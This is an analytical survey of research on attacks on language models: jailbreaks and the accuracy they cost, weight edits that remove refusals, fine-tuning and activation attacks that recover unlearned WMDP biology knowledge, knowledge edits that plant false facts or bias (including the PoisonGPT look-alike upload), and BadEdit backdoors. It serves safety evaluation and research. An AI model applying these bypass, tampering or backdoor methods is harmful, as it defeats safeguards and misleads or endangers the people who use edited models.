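Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models less capable as well as more likely to comply. They tested this in two settings where refusal would not affect the results. They gave Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behavior, the harmful requests with 37 jailbreaks applied. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both settings, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

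That trend may be partly an artifact, because the researchers measured how well each jailbreak overcame refusal by searching the replies for refusal phrases. A jailbreak that turns replies into gibberish leaves no refusal phrases, so it would look both effective and damaging.

Some jailbreaks still did well, and the best one averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Counting only the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request raised the average to at least 0.95. An attacker could also try them all, but would have to recognize the best reply, which is difficult without already knowing the answer.

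### The jailbreak tax

A judge can rate a wrong answer as specific and convincing. Even an expert who spots the errors can't tell whether the jailbreak caused them or the model would have made them without it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

The experiments used 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test set, 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, and some competition math. The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse one of these subjects, either through a system-prompt instruction that the jailbreaks could not alter or through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 70B model refused 95.5% of the grade-school problems. The refusal training did not noticeably affect scores on other subjects.

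For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and the model refused 92.8% of them. Because the odd wording might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

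tax = (A_original − A_jailbroken) / A_original

A_original is the model's accuracy before the refusal training. A_jailbroken is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got past refusal. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. If a jailbreak got it to attempt 800 of the 1,000 problems and it solved 600 of those, its accuracy would be 75% and the tax would be (93.9 − 75) / 93.9, or about 20%.

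Nikolić and colleagues report losses of up to 92% of a model's accuracy in math. In automated rewriting, a second language model keeps rephrasing the prompt until the target complies. With this method, the 70B model lost 91% of its accuracy on the grade-school problems, leaving about 8 correct answers for every 100 attempts.

Fine-tuning the model to answer again preserved most of its accuracy, but so did two methods that change only text. Countermanding the refusal instruction in the system prompt didn't reduce accuracy, and filling the prompt with 50 to 200 examples of answered questions reduced it only slightly. The important difference therefore seems to be how much a method disturbs the task, rather than whether it changes text or weights. An adversarial suffix found by string search leaves the request intact. On the math problems, it got past the refusal about as often as one method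 that rewrites the request, but the two differed greatly in how much accuracy was lost. Nikolić and colleagues single out the rewriting methods as the ones that hurt accuracy.

The experiment's design somewhat favored the low-effort methods. Telling the model to ignore an earlier instruction works well when that instruction is the source of the refusal, but real safety training is usually harder to override. The fine-tuning used correct answers in the forbidden subject, so it could have taught the model a little of the subject as well as removing its refusals.

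A low tax also doesn't mean that an attacker gets many correct answers, because the tax ignores refusals. The share of tasks completed, which is the quantity that comparative uplift compares, is

S = (share that gets past refusal) × A_original × (1 − tax)

On the biosecurity questions, the prompts full of examples got past refusal less than 20% of the time. The 70B model originally answered 79.2% of these questions correctly, so even with no tax an attacker would have gotten correct answers to fewer than 16%. The tax can also mislead because it compares accuracy on the questions that got through with accuracy on all of them, so a jailbreak that mostly unlocked hard questions would seem to reduce accuracy more than it did.

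The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy lost after a jailbreak, was not reliably lower for larger models or easier problems. It was about as high for Llama 405B as for the 8B and 70B models, and the rewriting methods had their highest tax on the grade-school problems, which were easier than the competition math. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, both rewriting methods got past refusal more than 99% of the time, and the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

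### The cost of weight edits

Nikolić and colleagues did not test an edit that removes refusal. Studies of such edits usually test the model on ordinary questions before and after the edit, which measures general damage but not accuracy on the requests the model used to refuse.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares several ways of making the edit. Three of them have complete results on the same three models. One of these methods searches automatically through many possible edits, and the other two calculate an edit in a single pass. The table gives the percentage of grade-school math problems solved.

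| Model | Original | Automated search | Single pass A | Single pass B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Seven of the nine edits changed the score by less than 2 points, which is within the likely error of the test. After the searched edit, Yi lost 18.8 points, or 26.5% of its original accuracy, while its scores for general knowledge and common sense each fell by less than 2 points.

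The single-pass edits appear to harm math performance less, but Young reported the number of remaining refusals only for the automated search. An edit that leaves most refusals in place could easily leave math performance unharmed. Each edit was also run only once, and Young's later study of older and newer models found that rerunning a search can change the result considerably.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for soldiers, measured both refusals and accuracy in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The company's 20-billion-parameter model, based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, answered only 3% of them. The researchers then edited the model at increasing strengths and tested each version on ten sets of military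 tasks and seven sets of general tasks. The table shows some of the versions, with losses as a percentage of the original score.

| Questions answered | Average loss, military tasks | Average loss, general tasks | Largest loss on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 10.7% |
| 69.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| 79.6% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| 88.2% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| 93.1% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 28.0% |
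| 82.7% | 34.2% | 10.3% | 46.0% |

Moderate edits reduced accuracy by 1% to 4% on average, but by much more on some tasks. Raising the share of questions answered from 88% to 93% doubled the average loss on military tasks, and the strongest edit in the table made the model less accurate and less likely to answer. If accuracy falls as much on the veterans' questions as on the military tasks, the number of useful answers stops growing once the model answers about 88% to 90% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong, and found that the edited version's reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes.

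They did not compare the edit with jailbreak prompts, and some unedited models answered many of the questions without either. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, answered 66.7% of the veterans' questions when asked directly, almost as many as the edited model in the second row. An attacker whose model refuses can often switch to another one.

The two studies differ on which skills an edit damages most. Young found the largest losses in math. In the military model, even the strongest edits had no clear effect on the same grade-school problems, while the score on a test of common misconceptions fell by up to 21.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested an edited Gemma 3 12B, which lost 18.2% on the math problems and 27.8% on a set of very hard science questions, with an average loss of 12.3% across tests. The damage seems to depend on the model and the edit, rather than on one skill that is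 always closely tied to refusal.

The edited Gemma model also casts doubt on KL divergence as a check for damage. People who make these edits often use it to measure how far an edit shifts the model's predicted probabilities on harmless prompts, with 0 meaning no change. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent. The edited Gemma model had a value of 0.10 and lost 12.3% on average, while the version of the military model that lost about 2% had a value of 0.43.

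### Willingness and ability in code models

The most direct evidence about tasks that a model used to refuse comes from Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted labeled examples of insecure code to train programs that detect vulnerabilities, so they asked three Qwen2.5-Coder models to rewrite safe Python programs to contain one well-known type of database flaw. Three detection programs checked the results, and two of the researchers inspected everything that any detection program flagged.

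Each model made three attempts at each of 20 long web applications and 50 short pieces of code, both before and after an edit to remove refusal. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Programs | Refused, before → after | Flaw inserted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Long | 0.0 → 1.7 | 31.7 → 25.0 |
| 3B | Short | 6.7 → 0.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 |
| 7B | Long | 73.3 → 0.0 | 21.7 → 90.0 |
| 7B | Short | 4.7 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 89.3 |
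| 14B | Long | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 88.3 |
| 14B | Short | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 96.7 |

The 14B model had refused every request before the edit and complied with nearly all of them afterward. The 3B model had refused almost none to begin with, and its success rate stayed low after the edit. When it failed, it had agreed to the task but couldn't do it. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

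The 7B model's results on long programs show the edit's effect most clearly. Before the edit, the model refused in 44 of 60 attempts and succeeded in 13 of the other 16, or 81%. Afterwards it succeeded in 54 of 60, or 90%. Sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish 81% from 90%, so the results are consistent with the edited model succeeding across all attempts about as often as the original did when it didn't refuse.

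Carleo and colleagues conclude that a model's willingness and ability are separate, and that ability grows with size. The evidence for the separation is good, but the evidence about size comes from three models in one family, and the 7B and 14B models did about equally well on long programs. The task was also easy for the two larger models, and nobody ran the programs to check that they worked. The edits had KL divergences of 1.39 to 1.57, which Young would call a significant shift, so a harder test might have revealed damage.

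The gain of 88 to 97 points for the 14B model is not comparative uplift, because the requests named the flaw openly and Carleo and colleagues did not try a jailbreak prompt or a less explicit request. The 7B model refused 73% of the long programs and only 5% of the short ones, although the instruction was essentially the same. Presenting the task differently might therefore have removed many refusals without any edit. In a pilot, unedited models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, did not refuse these requests.

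### Changed decisions where there was nothing to refuse

An edit may also change how a model behaves without making it less accurate. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with edited versions published by the same outside developer. Each model read the same briefings on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall the following week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions. The unedited models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

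The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen.

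None of this made the models better investors, and no version did better than holding the shares. The edited Gemma earned more than the original in weeks when share prices rose and lost more when they fell, as would be expected from a model biased toward predicting rises.

The extra optimism is the best-supported result because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The finding about uncertain language depended on a word list he finalized afterwards, and another registered prediction, about low confidence, failed. He also ran no control edit, such as removing a random direction, which Isaac and Gervais did in their security tests, so the optimism might come from removing refusal in particular or from any change to the weights.

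The edited Gemma's files also included an outdated formatting template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard a full run and repeat it with the original template. An ordinary user who downloaded that version might have gotten worse answers without knowing why.

A shift toward optimism could matter more to an attacker in long tasks than in single answers, because an agent that too readily assumes its last step worked may continue from a mistake. This is a guess, since the experiment covered only one kind of decision, in Polish, with the model in one role.

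### An edit compared with the best prompt

None of these studies compared a jailbreak prompt and a refusal-removing edit on the same accuracy test. Across studies, edits usually reduced accuracy less than automated rewriting of the prompt did. The worst edit in Young's comparison cut a model's accuracy on grade-school math by 26.5%, while rewriting cut a different model's accuracy on similar problems by 91%. After a good edit, the attacker can also ask the question plainly, without an elaborate prompt interfering with the task.

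That advantage shrinks or disappears against better prompts. Prompts full of examples had almost no jailbreak tax when they worked, and string search seems to have had a much lower tax than rewriting. On Qwen 7B, string search got past refusal as often as Arditi and colleagues' edit, so the two might remain about equal if only correct answers were counted. Nikolić and colleagues also cite AgentHarm, a test of models on harmful multi-step tasks, in which the one jailbreak tried caused little loss of ability.

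The title of a more recent paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), contradicts the jailbreak tax. Both papers could be right. The models that Nikolić and colleagues tested date from 2024, and a stronger model may be better at picking out the real question from a convoluted prompt. However, they saw no such improvement between the 8B and 405B versions of Llama, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The choice of jailbreak could explain it, since their results ranged from almost no loss to nearly total loss on the same model.

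The claim that an edit supplies no new skill is better supported, although a few scores rose after editing. Yi gained 1.5 points in math after a single-pass edit, but the standard error of that test is about 1.3 points. The 3B code model produced valid code for 95% of the short programs, up from 85%, because its replies became shorter and no longer ran out of space. The military model's score for following simple instructions, such as writing a minimum number of words, rose by up to 8.8% as the edits got stronger. That last gain may be real, but the model also got worse at nearly everything that required specialist knowledge.

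An edit therefore helps an attacker most when their open-weight model can do the task but refuses, and gives poor answers to the jailbreaks they can manage. If the strongest hosted models keep their abilities when jailbroken, prompting one of them may still be the better choice.

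## Recovering biology knowledge that had been trained away

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model contains the knowledge they want. Developers can therefore try to remove that knowledge through unlearning. If unlearning worked, an attacker who got past the refusals with a jailbreak or a weight edit would still get no useful answers. But most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Tampering with the model has restored it much more completely than standard prompt attacks have, although a prompt attack designed to recover unlearned knowledge closed much of the gap.

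### What WMDP-Bio measures

Researchers usually test biology unlearning with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions leave out the most dangerous information so that the test can be public, and instead cover knowledge that leads up to that information, resembles it or forms one part of it.

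Each question has four options. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and a score of 26% to knowing about 1%.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working series of steps. They tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

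A low score on a multiple-choice biology test may mean only that the model still contains the knowledge but no longer reveals it in its answers. A high score is also weak evidence of danger, because the usual scoring checks only which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability.

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, which later studies call RMU. It resembles steering, except that training builds the push into the weights:

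loss = ‖a′(h) − (a(h) + c·v)‖² + α‖a′(o) − a(o)‖²

Here h is hazardous text, o is ordinary text, a is the original model's activation, and a′ is the activation of the model in training. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text along a direction v, by an amount that c controls. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. In Li and colleagues' version, v points from "expert" toward "novice", while later studies describe RMU's push as random.

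On the chat model Zephyr 7B, this training cut the WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while a general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. It also removed introductory virology that students might legitimately want. The unlearned knowledge seemed hard to recover by prompting. A search for strings that would make a larger model answer a hazardous question succeeded quickly on the original version, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after seven hours. However, this test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Li and colleagues acknowledged that further training could restore the knowledge in an open model, and they presented unlearning mainly as a safeguard for hosted models.

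### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. Then they attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt: three automated string searches, one method in which a second language model repeatedly revised text added to the prompt, and one handwritten preamble. Of the six tampering attacks, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

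Each attack had to use the same change for every question, because a string tuned to a single question might push the model toward the right letter, which would not be evidence that it knew the answer.

For each method, Che and colleagues reported the version with the best unlearning score:

unlearning score = (WMDP-Bio score lost − general ability lost) / (original WMDP-Bio score − 0.25)

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and its general ability score by about 0.01. The method's unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, where 1 is ideal.

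The table gives WMDP-Bio scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how much of the lost score each kind of attack recovered, where full recovery means a return to the original model's 0.70. For example, RMU lowered the score by 0.44. The best prompt attack recovered 0.08 of that, or 18%, and the best tampering attack recovered 0.31, or 70%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompting | Recovered by tampering |
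|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% |
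| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% |

ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, seemed to work almost as well as rerouting until Che and colleagues tampered with the model and restored its full score. TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, was the only method that withstood the attacks, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so TAR's unlearning score was only 0.09.

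On this test, the comparative uplift from tampering was 0.23 for RMU, 0.33 for ELM and 0.38 for representation rerouting. For the original model it was −0.04, because the best prompt raised the score from 0.70 to 0.75 and the best tampering attack raised it only to 0.71. Tampering therefore had an advantage over prompting only where training had suppressed biology knowledge.

The original model's result also makes the prompt attacks look weaker. A prompt raised that model's score by 0.05 even though it had no lost knowledge to recover, so the prompt was probably just helping it take the test. For five of the eight methods, the best prompt added less than 0.05.

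Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to jailbreak nine other versions of Llama 3 8B. On the eight versions with refusal training, fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was an uncensored version, which had little refusal left to remove.

### Fine-tuning compared with activation attacks

Most of the recovery came from fine-tuning. A single training step raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That step used biology papers from outside the hazardous set, so the model probably recovered the answers rather than learning them from the new text. Che and colleagues say that 16 steps were enough to reverse the best unlearning, although some of their listed experiments ran for up to 50. Both amounts are tiny compared with the training that taught the model biology.

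The activation attacks applied one learned, general disturbance to every question. They were not designed to find the specific change that unlearning had made to the activations, so they were a weak test of what steering could do.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did look for that change in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, then removed the resulting directions while the unlearned model ran. They tested this on three versions of Zephyr 7B: a published RMU model, one trained with NPO, which makes hazardous answers less likely, and one trained to refuse questions on the same topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

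| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Removing directions from the RMU model's activations restored its original score. No weights changed, so the knowledge must still have been in them. This makes sense because RMU hides knowledge by pushing activations in certain directions, which leaves it vulnerable to anyone who can remove the push.

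This way of finding the directions is more useful as evidence about unlearning than as an attack. It requires the original model, and someone who has the original has no reason to recover anything from the unlearned copy. Łucki and colleagues could also use a fine-tuned copy in place of the original, but the fine-tuning would already have restored most of the knowledge.

The fine-tuning results are more worrying for open-weight models. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no hazardous content raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model's to 57.0% and the NPO model's to 52.7%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge and is no more robust than ordinary safety training. NPO held up best, but NPO training had already lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

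### A prompt attack designed for unlearning

In the study by Łucki and colleagues, text alone recovered about 70% of what the RMU model had lost, compared with 18% in the study by Che and colleagues. The studies used different base models, which may explain part of the gap. Łucki and colleagues also adapted their string search to RMU, which disrupts the activations once the model detects the hazardous subject. They looked for text that would prevent this detection.

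Removing directions scored 10.8 points higher than this stronger prompt attack on the RMU model, 1.7 points higher on the refusal-trained model, and 0.9 points lower on the NPO model. The much larger advantages for tampering in the 65-model study may therefore come partly from prompt attacks that were poorly suited to unlearned models.

Like other string searches, this one needed white-box access, and it needed that access to the original model as well. But the result is ordinary text that works across many questions. If the same model were available both as a download and through a hosted service, one person could find the text using the download and others could paste it into the service.

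A higher score after this attack didn't always mean that the model could help anyone. The RMU model normally writes gibberish when a hazardous topic comes up. Some of the added texts let it converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that restored the highest scores didn't necessarily let it converse.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

The worst behavior a tester finds by prompting is only a lower bound on what a user might find later, because a better prompt might always exist. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering with the model could give testers an upper estimate, even if users will only send it text.

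On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, but its staff didn't share the details with the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This rule of thumb is useful, but it can fail for stronger prompt attacks. In the jailbreaking experiment, Che and colleagues also used a commercial multi-turn attack, and tampering followed by a single request was generally no more successful.

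A tester might also want to know which models are most vulnerable to prompts, and an attack that gives a safe upper estimate may not show this. Suppose that prompts recover 2, 5 and 10 points on three models. An attack that recovers 40 points on all three doesn't distinguish between them. An attack that recovers 1, 3 and 6 points would rank them correctly, though it would underestimate how much prompts can recover.

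Disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text were the better predictors, and their success tended to rise and fall with that of the prompt attacks. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and only deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted its success. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 65 models would suggest, because nearly all of them are successive versions from eight training runs.

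Che and colleagues then combined the results of several attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on each model. They tested the predictions on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the calculation. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation r from 0.77 to 0.83. Squaring r shows that the share of variation explained would rise from 59% to 69%. However, the paper's chart reports squared values, so 0.77 and 0.83 may already be squared, which would make the gain 6 percentage points rather than 10.

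Even this modest gain may be somewhat inflated, because Che and colleagues compared the best set of prompt attacks with the best set of attacks of any kind. The larger pool includes every set in the smaller one, so its best result could not be worse. Adding tampering also did not consistently help predict the average, rather than worst-case, success of prompt attacks.

All of these models came from Llama 3 8B, and other model families may behave differently. Scores on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. Once Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio were of little use for predicting how a model would do on the other evaluation.

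### Whether unlearning has become more durable

Some newer unlearning methods resist fine-tuning much better than older ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, suggests that NPO, an older method, fails because it leaves a model at a point where even small changes to the weights undo the unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defense against this. In its tests, training on 60 examples from the hazardous set raised an NPO model's WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 63%, but a model with the defense reached only 36%.

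Training on hazardous text can teach a model new facts as well as bring back old ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) separates the two by dividing the facts into parts that share as little information as possible. The attacker trains on 80% of the facts, and the researchers measure recovery on the other 20%. With the paper's method, the score on a filtered version of WMDP-Bio rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, so the model still did no better than guessing. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also reports that an extra training stage reduced recovery in a small Llama model, whether the later fine-tuning was harmful or ordinary. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method resists fine-tuning and adapted prompt attacks, but for toxic language rather than biology.

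These results depend on how hard the researchers tried to break their own methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. The attacker trained on WMDP-Bio, excluding the held-out test questions, so some of the gain could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. That distinction hardly matters for someone who has a collection of hazardous papers to train on.

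Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even completely removing the information would not guarantee slow recovery. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at very different speeds. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights, a × b, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1. A small training step changes the product roughly in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times as fast with the same step size.

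Rosati and colleagues tested this idea on two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which had been developed with hazardous biology texts filtered out of its training data. After the same amount of fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on WMDP-Bio questions it hadn't trained on, and the filtered one scored 45.3%. Rescaling the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that didn't change its answers, raised its score after fine-tuning to 54.0%. Rescaling the unfiltered model lowered its score to 42.7%, which made it appear more resistant to fine-tuning than the filtered one.

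Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once such rescaling is accounted for, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling only the filtered model shrank the gap from about 15 points to 6. The remaining 6 points are hard to interpret because each model had three runs, and results varied by several points between runs.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found that fine-tuning still weakened their unlearning method, but that they could often reapply its change to the weights afterwards with little downside. A company that hosts a model and offers fine-tuning could do this to each customer's version before making it available. The developer of an open-weight model can't ensure this happens, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy can skip that step.

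## Planting false facts and hidden behaviour in a model others will use

So far, the person tampering with a model has mostly been the person who wants its answers. But someone can also alter an open-weight model and publish it, so that the victims are the people who use it later. A false statement in a prompt lasts for one conversation, and whoever wrote the prompt can see it. A false fact in the weights affects every conversation with every copy, and users have no text to inspect. (Models published with their refusals removed are different, because the people who download them usually want that change.)

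Prompting can imitate part of this. A company that runs a chatbot could put a false statement in a system prompt that its users never see, and *Position* (2025) points out that an attacker could alter a user's prompts on their way to a remote model. In both cases the attacker has to keep control of the service or the connection, while someone who publishes an altered model doesn't have to do anything further.

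### How an edit changes a fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it answers a factual question differently. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a widely used method while studying where models store facts. They treated one of a model's weight matrices as a lookup table. The input activation is the key and represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. The output activation is the value and carries facts about that subject, such as its location in Seattle.

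In simplified form, an edit that gives the key k a new value v changes the matrix's output for any input x by

change = (k · x / k · k)(v − Wk)

where W is the original matrix, so Wk is the old value. When x is k itself, the output becomes exactly v. When x is at right angles to k, nothing changes. If k is (1, 0) and a related subject has the key (0.8, 0.6), that subject gets 80% of the change, and the model may start giving wrong answers about it too. The full method reduces this interference by taking into account the keys that the matrix usually receives.

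Researchers judge an edit by whether it works on the edited fact, whether it also works when the question is paraphrased, and whether answers about other subjects stay the same. Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 false statements on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edit made the false answer more probable than the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% on paraphrases. For related subjects, the true answer was more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on the edited facts and their paraphrases, but the true answer was more probable in only 10.3% of cases for related subjects.

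Counting an edit as successful whenever the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one is lenient, because the model can still generate something else. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use such methods to add misinformation or bias to a model.

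### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed how an edited model could reach other people. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe editing GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark and the only one reported. There was little reason to expect a false claim about the Moon landing to affect that score. A broader benchmark might not have revealed the edit either, because no test can cover every fact an attacker might choose.

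Mithril Security didn't break into EleutherAI's account, so a victim would have had to overlook the missing letter in the account name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but no mention that the model spread false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security publicly admitted that the model was malicious. The company was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in making the danger look serious.

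### Misinformation and bias

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared editing a model's weights, fine-tuning a single layer and putting a false statement in the prompt, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some false claims were about everyday subjects (for example, that vaccines contain microchips), and others used specialist terms from fields such as medicine and geology.

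The table gives the percentage of answers that repeated the false claim, averaged over the five models. "Reworded subject" means the question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" instead of "vaccines". Before any intervention, no model gave the false answer to more than 5% of the direct questions.

| Method | Everyday claims, direct question | Everyday claims, reworded subject | Specialist claims, direct question | Specialist claims, reworded subject |
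|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | 73.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| False statement in the prompt | 92.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 53.4 |

The prompt was the most effective method on average, though on Llama 3 8B the edit did better on direct questions about everyday claims, 90% to 76%. An attacker who could put text into a stranger's conversation would have little reason to edit the model. The advantage of editing is that it affects people whose prompts the attacker doesn't control, which these success rates don't measure.

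Chen and colleagues planted a single stereotyped sentence in Llama 3 8B and then asked questions for which the right answer was that there was not enough information. When they planted a sentence about gender by editing the model's weights, biased answers also increased on most other subjects, including race and religion. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, but putting the sentence in the prompt had a much smaller one. Because they compared the results with an unedited model, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the biased sentence and how much from editing in general.

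They also report that a single edit barely affected general ability. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 99.60% to 99.56% on grade-school math. The math result is weak evidence, because 99.6% is implausibly high for a model of this size and well above what the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored on the same test in the jailbreak tax experiments. If the scoring was too lenient, it could have missed some damage. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes led to similar scores to the harmful ones, so these scores can't be used to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

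### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by editing their weights, then compared the results with fine-tuning on poisoned data. One backdoor made the models label any movie review containing the trigger as negative. The last column of the table gives accuracy on an unrelated question-answering test.

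| Model and method | Training examples | Time | Success with trigger | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unaltered | – | – | 0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, edited | 15 | 2 minutes | 100% | 44.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 67,349 | 130 minutes | 99.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-J, unaltered | – | – | 0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-J, edited | 15 | 6 minutes | 100% | 55.5% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 67,349 | 270 minutes | 99.5% | 40.2% |

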